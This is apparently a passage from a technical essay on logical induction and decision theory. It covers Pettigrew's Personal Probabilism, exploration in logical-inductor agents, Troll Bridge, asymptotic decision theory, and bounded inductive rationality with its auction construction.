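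The reading also offers a little advice for the present. Suppose a mathematician gives 50 per cent to every conjecture that a certain heuristic produces, even though every one checked so far has been true. She can see that a very simple strategy would win money from her for ever if she continued, and she can change her policy immediately. But the criterion sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so she complies whether she changes after 20 confirmed conjectures or after 20 million.

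The norm is like a resolution to start saving money, with no deadline. Only putting it off forever breaks the resolution, so delaying one more day never does. The norm still constrains an immortal reasoner, who has to start at some point. But a reasoner who knows she will stop on day N can put off starting every day until then without breaking it.

We could still fault her policy for what she would have done if she had continued. This works for a computer program, because its code determines what it would do on every later day. It is less clear that there is any fact about what prices a human mathematician would set in a billion years. Even for a program, the criterion permits any nonsensical early prices that the code eventually abandons, so we need another reason to judge such code bad.

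### Judging a reasoner by what she has ruled out

Another way to weaken the classical argument does apply to a single day. In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's suggestion about what "whatever happens" should mean. He argues that being rational means doing the best you can with limited resources and from your own limited perspective, so it isn't irrational to choose an option that is worse than another in every logically possible world if you have had no chance to work that out. The worlds that count are the ones Hacking called *personally possible*, those you have not yet ruled out by observation, proof or any other kind of thinking.

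A Dutch book then shows irrationality only if the reasoner loses in every world that is personally possible for her. De Finetti's mathematics still works, and gives a norm Pettigrew calls *Personal Probabilism*, which requires her probabilities to be a weighted average of the truth assignments she has not ruled out. Pettigrew's example has three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact the sentence "A or B".

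| What the reasoner has worked out | Truth assignments left | What the norm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | No restriction |
| C means "A or B" | 4 | C is at least as probable as A and as B, and no more probable than their sum |
| A and B are not both true | 3 | The probability of C is the sum of the other two |

Pettigrew does not endorse Dutch book arguments, but he shows that an argument from accuracy, which involves neither bookmakers nor infinite time, leads to the same norm. Suppose a reasoner gives 70 per cent to a sentence and 70 per cent to its negation, and we measure inaccuracy by adding the squares of the errors. Whichever sentence is true, her inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If she gave 50 per cent to each, it would be 0.5. She can see without more information that the second pair is more accurate, so she has a reason to change her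 probabilities now.

Personally possible worlds closely resemble the plausible worlds of logical induction, but the two norms make nearly opposite demands. The logical induction criterion allows a reasoner to price a sentence and its negation at 70 cents each for any finite number of days, while Pettigrew's norm, Personal Probabilism, forbids this once she recognizes one as the negation of the other. But Personal Probabilism permits her to give "run 1,000 outputs a digit" a probability of 2 per cent until the result arrives, even if the previous 999 runs produced digits, because she has not ruled out a world in which this run is different. If she made that mistake on every run for ever, she would violate the criterion but not Personal Probabilism. The two norms don't conflict over any finite period, because the criterion allows the first N price lists to satisfy Personal Probabilism, however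 large N is.

Pettigrew also explains how a reasoner should respond to a proof. She spreads her probability over the worlds she has not yet ruled out, in some way that fits her current beliefs, then deletes the worlds the proof rules out and scales up the rest. Suppose she knows that C is "A or B", and gives 1/4 to A, 2/3 to B and 3/4 to C. The only weights that fit are 2/12 for both A and B, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If she then proves that A and B are not both true, she deletes the world where both are true and divides the other weights by 10/12. Her probability falls from 25 per cent to 10 for A, from about 67 per cent to 60 for B, and from 75 per cent to 70 for C. This is definite advice that she can follow right away, but the result depends entirely on the probabilities she started with, which the norm barely constrains.

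The norm may also require more than Pettigrew allows. He considers the objection that a sentence might be true in every world a reasoner hasn't ruled out, without her noticing. He replies that she can't have ruled out every world where the sentence is false without realizing it. This seems too quick. Suppose she has proved A₁ one day, "A₁ implies A₂" the next, and so on up to A₁₀₀₀. Each proof rules out some worlds, and A₁₀₀₀ is true in all those that remain, but she may never have followed the chain to the end. In less orderly cases, nobody knows an efficient method for working out what many small results jointly imply. Pettigrew could answer that she has ruled out only the worlds she has noticed are impossible. The norm would then require her to be consistent about what she already sees, which is less than it appeared to require.

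### When further thought is worth the cost

Personal Probabilism seems to allow a lazy reasoner who never proves anything to believe almost whatever she likes, because she has ruled out hardly any worlds. Pettigrew answers this with a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. According to the theorem, someone facing a decision should never expect information that takes no effort to get to make the decision worse, and should expect it to help if it might change her choice. Logical information rarely comes without effort, but the theorem still provides a test. She ought to work out whether a claim is true if she expects the improvement in her decision to outweigh the effort.

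For example, suppose that a ticket costs $4 and pays $10 if φ is true, and that she gives φ a probability of 50 per cent. If she buys it without further thought, she expects to gain $1. If she first finds out whether φ is true, she has an even chance of gaining $6 and otherwise doesn't buy, so she expects to gain $3. Finding out is therefore worth $2 to her. If the calculation would take time worth $1.50 to her, she should do it, and Pettigrew would criticize her if she didn't.

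This makes the standard depend on the person. A logic teacher who has derived a law a hundred times has no excuse for doubting it, while a first-year student who would need an hour to check it may have a good one. It also explains why logical omniscience looked like an ideal, since a reasoner who could think instantly and without effort would have no reason to remain ignorant of any logical truth. A logical inductor becomes fully coherent only after infinite time, whereas a reasoner in Pettigrew's account does so when thinking takes no time or effort. A very fast computer would come close to that ideal for the tautologies in most of his examples, but no computer could do so for arithmetic, by the theorem of Mercier and colleagues.

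Unlike the logical induction criterion, Good's test takes account of the reasoner's deadline, but it also has limits. Estimating what a calculation is worth also takes time, so the test is better suited to judging a reasoner afterwards than to guiding her while she works. The test also needs a starting probability. If she gave φ 10 per cent instead of 50, she would turn the ticket down without further thought, and finding out whether φ is true would be worth only 60 cents, so she should not spend $1.50 on it. Whether she should keep thinking on day N depends on her probability for φ that day, and neither Personal Probabilism nor the logical induction criterion determines whether that probability should be 10 per cent or 50.

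## From probabilities to choices: where the criterion stops constraining action

An agent can have good probabilities and still choose badly. As Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, LIA is not a decision procedure. It supplies only probabilities, so an agent also needs a rule for turning them into actions. Under the most natural rule, an agent can make the same serious mistake every day forever without giving any trader a chance to profit from it.

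### Five dollars or ten

Suppose that every day an agent takes either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as it can get. Let Aₙ be the bill it takes on day n, and let Uₙ be the number of dollars that the bill turns out to be worth. The agent uses a logical inductor's prices to work out

Eₙ(Uₙ, given Aₙ = 5) and Eₙ(Uₙ, given Aₙ = 10),

and takes the bill with the higher figure. The action and the payoff can both be logical facts, since the action is the output of the agent's own program and another program can calculate the payoff. Assume that the deductive process releases both facts the next day, and that nothing it released earlier settles what either bill is worth.

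Suppose the agent wrongly assigns 60 per cent probability to the claim that the ten-dollar bill is a worthless forgery. It expects 4 dollars from the ten and 5 from the five, so it takes the five and receives what it expected. It learns nothing about the ten, so it makes the same choice the next day.

A trader who believes the ten is genuine would like to bet on this, but the bet has to be conditional on the agent taking the ten. The trader can build such a bet from ordinary shares. Suppose "the agent takes the ten" costs a hundredth of a cent, and "the agent takes the ten and gets ten dollars" costs 40 per cent of that. The trader buys one share of the second sentence and sells four-tenths of a share of the first, so the two payments cancel. If the agent takes the ten, the trader gains 60 cents if the bill is genuine and loses 40 cents if it is forged. But the agent always takes the five,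 which makes both sentences false, so no money ever changes hands.

Scott Garrabrant argued that this can happen in a logical inductor, using a construction in which one trader starts with most of the wealth. That trader places conditional bets that keep the expected payoff from taking the $10 near zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 never settle because the agent never takes it. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bets every day. The agent forgoes $5 a day forever, and the market still meets the logical induction criterion.

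The cause is visible in the formula for the expected payoff from the ten. If the bill is worth either ten dollars or nothing, the agent's figure is

10 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 10) ÷ Pₙ(Aₙ = 10).

The agent never takes the ten, so both prices tend to zero, as they should. In the trader's example, the price in the numerator is 0.00004 dollars when it should be 0.0001, an error of less than a hundredth of a cent. Later, both prices and the error may be a thousand times smaller, but the ratio still gives 4 dollars. The criterion forces the error in each price to vanish, but it doesn't control the ratio of two prices that are both vanishing.

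So neither more time nor a faster logical inductor would help. If convergence were instant, both prices would be zero from the first day, and their ratio would be undefined.

Garrabrant's construction is less secure if a proof that the ten is genuine arrives before the agent chooses. In *Passing Troll Bridge*, Alex Appel points out that LIA's Budgeter routine doesn't limit bets that can't lose in any plausible world. Once the deductive process has released "if the agent takes the ten, it gets ten dollars", even a very small trader can buy as many shares of that claim as the largest number it can write down, and so overwhelm the wealthy trader. Appel concludes that the argument for logical inductors settling on different bills is invalid as it stands, and suspects that a suitable order of proofs could push any given logical inductor towards either bill.

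This objection works for an agent that can prove in advance what each action would bring about. But a logical inductor is meant for choices whose consequences the agent can't prove in time, and in those cases the mistake still goes uncorrected because the bets that would correct it are called off.

### The price of forced exploration

One remedy is exploration, which means taking an action that doesn't look best in order to learn its result. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose price has fallen below 1 cent. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" fell that low, the agent would take the ten, and the price would be wrong. The price therefore can't stay below 1 cent, and the agent ends up taking the ten about one day in 100, on days that no efficient trader can predict. The denominator of the ratio then no longer tends to zero, and traders who know that the ten is genuine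 start to profit.

After the agent has learned to prefer the ten, it still takes the five on about 1 per cent of days. Each of those days costs 5 dollars, so exploration costs an average of 5 cents a day for as long as it continues.

The learning period may cost much more. The earlier bound on winnings in LIA gives a rough figure. Suppose the reinvesting trader in 20th place has a budget of one dollar and bets that the ten is genuine whenever the conditional price is 50 cents or less, which is when the agent prefers the five. Its money grows by at least half on every exploratory round. It can't win more than about 6.3 million dollars, so the agent can go through at most 38 exploratory rounds with the wrong preference. If the agent explores 1 per cent of the time, those take about 3,800 rounds, and it gives up nearly 19,000 dollars over that period. Exploring one time in 1,000 would cut the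 permanent cost to half a cent a round but stretch the learning period to about 38,000 rounds.

An agent with 1,000 rounds ahead of it thus has no assurance that it will ever switch. This part of the trouble comes from slow learning, so instant convergence would remove it, but the 5 cents would remain. Even the limit theorem for the exploring agent guarantees only that the proportion of days on which the agent takes the five keeps coming back down to about 1 per cent, not that it stays there.

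All of this assumes that the agent faces the same choice repeatedly. An agent that chooses once gains nothing from exploration, because it has no later round in which to use the result. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on her conjecture can't try it in 1 per cent of cases, because she has only one case. If she has many similar decisions to make, she can treat them as a series, but only if she knows that they are similar.

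Forced exploration is more dangerous when choices are irreversible. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski (2021) gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent forced to explore will eventually press. If the chance of pressing it is 1 per cent each round, the chance that the agent has pressed it is 63 per cent after 100 rounds and over 99 per cent after 500.

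Demski prefers agents that experiment only when they expect the information to be worth what they give up for it, which resembles Good's test for whether to keep thinking. By that standard, the agent with the suspect ten-dollar bill would try it if it planned more than one day ahead. Trying the ten costs it an expected dollar today, and the 40 per cent chance that the bill is genuine adds an expected 2 dollars to every later day. But if the agent were certain that the ten was worth exactly 4 dollars, it would have no reason to try it, and no trader could profit from its certainty. Whether the agent explores therefore depends on beliefs that the criterion does not constrain. Demski hoped for a theorem that an agent that experiments in this way learns well if it is confident that no action would be catastrophic, and expected some such assumption to be unavoidable.

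A result from outside logical induction suggests that a better exploration schedule would not remove the difficulty. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for agents that learn in an unknown environment. The strong standard requires the agent's future rewards to approach the best possible from its current position, and the paper proves that no agent can meet it. Roughly, an agent has to keep exploring because it may otherwise miss something better, but exploring means repeatedly choosing worse options. The weak standard requires only that the shortfall, averaged over time, approach zero. Whether any agent can meet it depends on how the agent discounts future rewards, and the agent the paper describes is not computable. Because both standards compare the agent with the best it can do from its current position, an agent that has already pressed Demski's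 button could satisfy them.

### When the payoff depends on a prediction

Exploration also fails when somebody rewards the agent for being predictable. In a simplified version of an example of Garrabrant's, the agent again takes a five or a ten and knows that both are genuine, but it also receives a bonus of $100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the five".

If the agent nearly always takes the ten, that price is about 1 cent and the bonus is a dollar. It gets 11 dollars on ordinary days and 6 when it explores. If it nearly always takes the five, the bonus is 99 dollars, and it gets 104 on ordinary days and 109 when it explores. Either way, it learns from exploring that the ten pays 5 dollars more, so it settles on the ten and averages about 11 dollars a day, whereas a policy of taking the five would have earned about 104.

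This is a form of Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have disagreed about since the 1960s. A causal decision theorist would defend the agent, because the bonus is already fixed when the agent chooses and taking the five doesn't raise it. Someone who could choose the agent's policy in advance would still have it take the five. This disagreement doesn't depend on how accurate the prices are. The agent's expectations are correct for every action in every round, and a market that converged instantly would lead it to the same choice.

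The prisoner's dilemma gives a similar result. Suppose each player gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. The agent's opponent has about as much computing power as the agent, and tries to predict the agent's move and match it. Both start by cooperating. The opponent can't foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so each one earns the agent 5 dollars, and the agent learns to defect more often. The opponent then learns to predict this new habit and defects too, so both end up with 1 dollar a round. The agent never connects its own change of habit with the opponent's, because its experiments were all actions the opponent couldn't predict.

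### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, proofs lead an agent to a bad decision. The agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason. Sam Eisenstat devised the underlying example. An earlier version without the troll, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, gives the agent a choice between a safe action that yields 5 and an action that yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't.

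In the purely logical version of Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. A safe crossing is worth 10, an explosion −10, and staying put 0. The agent searches for proofs of what each action would bring, and crosses only if it has proved a better result for crossing than for staying. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Peano arithmetic proves X as follows.

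1. Suppose that arithmetic proves X and the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only after proving that crossing pays more than staying, so arithmetic proves two different payoffs for crossing. It also proves that the agent crosses, since that is the result of a finite computation. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10, so X is true.
4. Hence, if arithmetic proves X, then X is true. Arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves this conditional.
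5. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, arithmetic can prove "if X is provable, then X" only if it also proves X. So it proves X.

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, it could have crossed safely. Staying is excusable as caution, since the agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But its certainty that crossing would lead to disaster is harder to defend, because crossing a bridge can't make arithmetic inconsistent.

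An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross, even though it could treat inconsistency as a small risk. Suppose it follows a rule of crossing whenever it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses under that rule. By a similar argument, the agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion, so it refuses to cross without weighing the risk. It would refuse even if it stood to lose a millionth of a unit in the explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing.

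For an agent built on a logical inductor, the bad reason for crossing is exploration. *Passing Troll Bridge* uses payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for an explosion and 0.5 for staying. In the argument that follows, Xₙ is the sentence "if the agent crosses on day n, the bridge blows up".

1. Suppose that the deductive process releases a proof of Xₙ in time for the choice on day n.
2. Traders buy Xₙ, and the expected payoff from crossing falls below 0.5.
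3. The agent now crosses only if it is exploring.
4. The troll blows up the bridge under every exploring agent, so Xₙ is true.
5. A proof of Xₙ therefore makes Xₙ true, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

(The last step needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.) According to Demski, the agent may cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, then find the proof and never cross on purpose again. This makes Troll Bridge different from ordinary bad luck in learning. An agent that learns only from experience and starts out optimistic can keep crossing, because the troll punishes only exploration, whereas the agent that reasons about proofs stops regardless of its initial beliefs.

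The weak point is the second step, which requires the price to respond quickly enough to the proof. Appel thought Demski's argument looked sketchy and examined this step in detail. If the price jumps to a dollar as soon as a proof appears, the agent probably fails. Appel found that the published algorithm also seems to move the price fast enough for the agent to fail, because a trader can place the unlimited bets described earlier without risk once a proof exists.

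Appel then changed the algorithm so that no trader can buy more shares in a day than its remaining budget allows. A wealthy trader, which Appel calls the enforcer, buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than about 51 cents. Most crossings are safe, so the enforcer tends to profit and its opponents tend to run out of money. The price stays above 50 cents, and the agent crosses every day except when exploration makes it stay. The proof is incomplete because it relies on a plausible but unproved claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls and on the assumption that news of explosions doesn't arrive faster than news of safe crossings. The modified market also isn't strictly a logical inductor, because a trader can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on sentences that are already settled. Appel says every theorem in the 2016 paper still holds for it, however.

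So on Troll Bridge, faster convergence makes the failure more certain, and the agent that crosses does so because its prices respond slowly to proofs. Demski finds this kind of escape unprincipled. Other things being equal, a reasoner should believe a theorem once she has seen the proof, and it would be strange to make an exception because believing it leads to a worse outcome in one decision problem. This criticism of Appel's repair, which Appel also calls a hack, seems right, but Demski still needs to find another step of the argument to reject.

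### Choosing as if one didn't know

Garrabrant described a second obstacle that exploration doesn't remove. Each day a random bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit before it chooses between the five and the ten. A powerful predictor doesn't know the bit but can work out what the agent would do in either case. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a 100-dollar bonus if the predictor expects it would have taken the five had the bit been 0.

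| Policy | Payoff if the bit is 0 | Payoff if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the ten | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take the five | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take the five if the bit is 0 and the ten if it is 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.50 |

The agent learns to take the ten every time. When the bit is 0, no bonus is available and the ten is worth more. When the bit is 1, its present action has no effect on what it would have done if the bit had been 0. Although it makes the better choice in each situation, it averages 10 dollars a round instead of 57.50. People who keep secrets or play poker face a similar problem. Someone who behaves the same way whether or not she has something to hide loses a little on ordinary days but reveals less when she does have something to hide.

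Before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to the policy in the last row. *Updateless* decision theory makes this commitment part of its decision rule. The agent chooses a whole policy using the probabilities it had before it learned the bit, and then carries the policy out. A Bayesian can do this because her prior is a well-defined set of beliefs from before the evidence, and she can go back to it.

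A logical inductor has no such starting point. If the agent chooses its policy using an early day's prices, they may be nonsense and too poor to plan with. If it uses a more recent day's prices, it may already know the fact it was supposed to ignore. Universal inductors, which condition a single market on the theorems proved so far, were partly meant to supply a usable prior, but Garrabrant reports that they don't work for this purpose.

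The agent would make this mistake even if prices converged instantly, because it acts on everything it knows. The usual cure fails for a separate reason, the poor quality of early prices. A theory that guaranteed sensible beliefs by some early day might make that cure available.

### Asymptotic decision theory

A more ambitious repair replaces conditional probabilities with explicit models of the decision problem. The fullest account is *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which Appel posted in 2018. Its central idea is an *embedder*, a program that takes a strategy as input and calculates the payoff the strategy would earn. The agent has a finite list of strategies, a finite list of embedders, and a logical inductor that learns the true payoff soon after each round. On each round, the agent does the following.

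1. It tests every embedder by putting itself in as the strategy. If the expected payoff differs from what the agent really expects to get by more than a tolerance, which shrinks over time, it sets that embedder aside. Appel calls this the reality filter.
2. For each embedder that passes, it estimates what the best strategy on its list would earn there.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest estimate and follows the best strategy for it.

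The choice between the two bills shows how this avoids forced exploration. In one embedder the ten is genuine, and in another it is a forgery. While the agent takes the five, both correctly calculate that it gets 5 dollars, so both pass the filter. The first embedder gives the higher estimate, so the agent takes the ten. If the bill is genuine, the agent gets ten dollars and the estimate was correct. If the bill is a forgery, the first embedder has overestimated the payoff and eventually fails the filter, and the agent returns to the five. Bets about the action not taken can also settle, because the result of running an embedder on the strategy "always take the ten" is a mathematical fact whatever the agent does.

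Asymptotic decision theory also handles a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor. A predictor with less computing power than the agent puts a million dollars in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and a second box holds a thousand. An agent that explores ends up with the thousand, because the predictor can't foresee the rare rounds when the agent explores by taking both boxes, and the agent learns from those rounds to take both. An embedder can put "always take one box" into both the predictor's calculation and the agent's choice. The agent then learns that this strategy earns the million and adopts it.

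The theory deals with one choice at a time, so it has no account of plans, and its optimism is dangerous when a choice is irreversible. It also can't safely work with an infinite list of embedders. In Appel's example, a button gives an electric shock every time it is pressed. Under one embedder, the button is pleasant from the second press on, under another from the third, and so on. However many shocks the agent has had, the next press will be pleasant under some embedder that has not yet failed, so the agent keeps pressing.

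The original paper on the theory claimed that the agent would do at least as well in the long run as every strategy on its list. Appel shows that this is false. Suppose a predictor works out which of two boxes the agent's best-strategy routine will take, and puts a thousand dollars in the other. The agent also values one of the boxes at 10 dollars for its looks. After each round the agent can calculate that the other box would have paid more, so it takes each box about half the time, never gets the thousand, and earns roughly 5 dollars a round. Always taking the same box would earn about 500. Better probabilities wouldn't help, because the agent is right each time about what the other strategy would have earned.

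The problem could be called unfair, since it singles out one decision procedure for punishment. Appel agrees, but notes that it passes the usual test of fairness, under which anyone who takes the same box gets the same payoff. Appel proposed a stricter definition of a fair problem, but found it inadequate too.

Another dispute concerns the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each would rather go straight while the other swerves. *Where Does ADT Go Wrong* argues that two agents of this kind would crash, because each would optimistically adopt an embedder in which the other driver sees it coming and gives way. Appel replies that this embedder would keep predicting a win while the agent kept crashing, so it would fail the reality filter and the agent would learn to swerve. The reply seems correct about the limit, but it doesn't bound the number of crashes before the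 filter rejects the embedder, and even one crash may be fatal.

When Appel wrote, it was still unknown whether some version of the claimed guarantee holds. Appel conjectured that the agent does as well as the best response to every embedder that keeps passing the filter, in problems that meet the stricter definition of fairness. After one failed attempt to prove the conjecture and two to disprove it, Appel suspected it was false. In a variant of chicken with randomized choices, the agent seemed to end up switching unpredictably between two embedders and earned less than either led it to expect, but Appel couldn't establish that the example met the conditions. The theory also fails the problem with the random bit because it is not updateless.

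### Separating "if I did" from "given that I do"

Andrew Critch, a co-author of the 2016 paper, suggested in slides for a talk that year that the approach that had worked for logical uncertainty might also work for decision theory and for the question of what would follow from a false mathematical statement. Demski's 2021 proposal is in that spirit. The agent keeps its conditional expectations but chooses using separate counterfactual expectations, which estimate what would happen if it took each action. Traders bet directly on these counterfactual expectations. The only basic requirement is that the counterfactual for the action the agent takes must match what actually happens.

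This blocks the Troll Bridge argument. A proof that crossing leads to disaster lowers the conditional expectation, but the counterfactual expectation can stay high, so the agent may still cross for a good reason, and the proof fails. Demski still wants the two expectations to agree in situations the agent actually encounters, without the agent computing one from the other, because he argues that a bookmaker can Dutch-book any agent for whom they differ.

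It is hard to find a market that learns such counterfactuals. Suppose a small box holds 1 dollar, and a large box holds 10 dollars if a perfect predictor expects the agent to leave the small one behind. Some traders believe that taking both boxes always adds a dollar to what the agent would otherwise get. Others believe that leaving the small box brings 10 dollars and taking both brings only 1. The agent leaves the small box and gets 10 dollars, as both groups expected. They still disagree about whether taking both would have brought 11 dollars or 1, and nobody will ever observe the answer. If most of the money backs 11, the price can stay there for ever, and the traders who bet on 1 may never get their stakes back. As with the ten-dollar bill, this error would remain even if the market converged instantly on every fact the agent can observe.

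Bets that the market refunds when the agent takes the other action would avoid that trap. But ordinary bets of this kind, built from shares as in the first example, respond to proofs in the way the Troll Bridge argument depends on. Demski wanted a contract that refunds the stake without responding to proofs this way, which means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability. He had not constructed one, and he expected the agent would probably still need some rule to stop it from becoming certain of its own actions. None of his suggestions deals with updatelessness.

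*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) also studies agents that must predict one another, but it starts from Bayesian players in infinite games rather than logical induction. Each player uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. When several such players share any unknown computable environment, their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. This result covers agents that react to one another, where simple exploration failed. But it too holds only in the limit, and an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for everyone, such as mutual defection, the only equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

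## A criterion for choices: agents that must test promising strategies

The repairs described so far are attempts to act safely on a logical inductor's probabilities. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, instead place a requirement on the agent's choices. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), as they call it, must test strategies whose predicted reward is higher than it expects to get, and follow those whose predictions prove accurate. It doesn't have to assign probabilities to anything.

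### Promises, tests and records

The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In round t it sees a finite list of options, chooses one, and gives an estimate eₜ of the reward it will receive. It then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1, which we can read as dollars. By design, the theory leaves undefined what reward the other options would have given, because beliefs about untaken actions trapped the agents in the previous section.

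A *hypothesis* is a strategy for the same series of problems. In each round it recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The criterion is defined relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, such as all 8-megabyte programs. Most of the theorems use the set of all programs whose running time is at most a constant multiple of some function g(t), and "efficient" here means running within that limit rather than in polynomial time.

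The criterion has two conditions. *No overestimation* concerns the average

[(e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T)] ÷ T.

For every margin ε > 0, there must be a round after which this average never exceeds ε. The agent may underestimate its rewards by any amount.

The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in round t if the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects (hₜ > eₜ), and *tests* it by choosing the option it recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over its tests so far. For example, a hypothesis that promised 60 cents on each of two tests and delivered 50 and 40 has a record of −30 cents. The agent *covers* a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record's values in the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis tend to minus infinity. Each test can lower the record by at most a dollar, so an agent that covers a hypothesis but rejects it infinitely often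 must also test it infinitely often.

Neither condition constrains the agent's choices much on its own. An agent that always estimates zero never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and one that always estimates a dollar covers every hypothesis without learning anything, because it never rejects any. When both conditions hold, coverage raises the agent's estimates to the level that reliable hypotheses promise, and no overestimation requires its rewards to keep up with those estimates.

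Without promises, biased testing can mislead an agent that follows whichever strategy has the best average results, as Oesterheld and colleagues show. Suppose each round offers a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the number it picks. One strategy always picks the largest. A worse one picks the smallest number above a half, if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the better strategy only in rounds with no number above a half, and the worse one only in the other rounds, the worse one will have the higher average. Promises prevent this. If a hypothesis recommends the largest number and promises exactly that amount, its promise always holds, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

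### A sure 15 cents or a bet on a digit of pi

Suppose that in each round t the agent can take either 15 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit of pi in position 2ᵗ is a 7. Somebody works out the digit and pays any winnings before the next round. Assume that one such digit in ten is a 7 and that no program with as much time as the agent can detect a pattern. An agent following ordinary decision theory would have to calculate the digit, which this one has no time to do. The tickets pay 10 cents on average, so the sensible choice is the 15 cents. The criterion leads the agent to that choice as follows.

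1. Consider the hypothesis that recommends the 15 cents and promises 15 cents. Its record is zero however often the agent tests it, so the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 15 cents.
2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 15 cents in the limit.
3. Tickets pay 10 cents on average. If the agent buys a ticket in a fraction f of the rounds, its average reward is 15 − 5f cents, so f must tend to zero.

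The agent may still have to buy an occasional ticket. If the agent expects 15 cents and a hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises 20 cents, the hypothesis outpromises the agent in every round, so the agent has to keep testing it. Each test costs the agent 5 cents on average, but the tests become too rare to affect its average reward.

If the sure sum is 5 cents instead, the agent has to learn to buy the ticket. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents gains about a cent per test, so its record can't tend to minus infinity and the agent must eventually expect at least 9 cents. The same argument works for any promise below 10 cents. If some efficient program could compute the digits, a hypothesis could recommend the ticket exactly when it wins. With a sure sum of 15 cents, the agent would then have to average at least 23.5 cents.

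Oesterheld and colleagues prove general versions of these results. Suppose that each round has an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent chooses it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and calculate Lₜ. In the limit, a BRIA's average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. A BRIA that can always take a guaranteed sum therefore earns at least that much on average, which protects it from Dutch books in the long run. The same bound holds, with probability 1, for lotteries with independent random payoffs if an efficient program can calculate their expected values.

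It also holds for pseudorandom payoffs if neither the agent nor the hypotheses can predict them. An agent that could predict the digits might test the ticket only in rounds when the ticket would lose, giving a good hypothesis a bad record.

### An auction for control of the next choice

Oesterheld and colleagues construct an agent that meets the criterion by auctioning each decision among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has some wealth, which starts at zero and grows by a small allowance every round. A round then works like this:

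1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and takes the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winning hypothesis pays its bid and receives the reward.

In the paper's example, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n · i²) dollars in round n. The total each hypothesis has received grows without limit over the rounds, but the amount paid to all hypotheses in a single round shrinks towards zero.

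The agent doesn't overestimate on average, because the winning bidder loses the amount of each overestimate, and bidders can't lose more than their allowances. The auction also ensures coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis has too little money to bid what it promises, which means it has less than a dollar. Since its allowance grows without limit, the hypothesis must have lost nearly all of that money on tests, so its record must be very poor.

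The auction avoids the problem where an agent takes five dollars forever because it wrongly believes the ten is forged. A pessimistic hypothesis can't stop the agent from trying an option, because a low bid loses to a higher one.

It also takes much less computation than LIA, which has to search for prices that balance every trader's orders. The agent only has to find the highest bid in a finite list, because it can add hypotheses gradually. If the hypotheses run in time g(t), the agent's running time is g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as the designer likes.

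The agent needs at least some more computing time than its hypotheses. If it were as fast as they are, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a dollar. The agent could never test that hypothesis, because it would never choose what the hypothesis recommended. It would then have to estimate its reward at a full dollar in almost every round that offered a choice, and those estimates would be too high unless its actual rewards were close to a dollar.

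The proof that the auction works also gives a bound for a finite number of rounds. Suppose that in the digit example the hypothesis that recommends the 15 cents is first on the list. After one round it has a dollar, and its wealth never falls, because its reward always covers its bid. The agent's estimate is therefore at least 15 cents in every later round. Its overestimates can't add up to more than the total allowance, which is about $12 over 1,000 rounds. So the agent earns at least $137 in 1,000 rounds, compared with $150 for always taking the sure sum. The logical induction criterion gives no such bound, and neither does the BRIA criterion without the auction.

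The assurance depends heavily on the order of the list. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 10 cents and a sure 15 cents. The first hypothesis on the list recommends the 10 cents and promises exactly that. A hypothesis that recommends the 15 cents can't win until it has saved more than 10 cents. The table shows how long this takes if no other hypothesis interferes. The last column uses a more generous allowance that also satisfies the paper's conditions.

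| Place on the list | Rounds needed with an allowance of 1/(n · i²) | Rounds needed with an allowance of 1/(√n · i²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 | about 12,000 | 33 |
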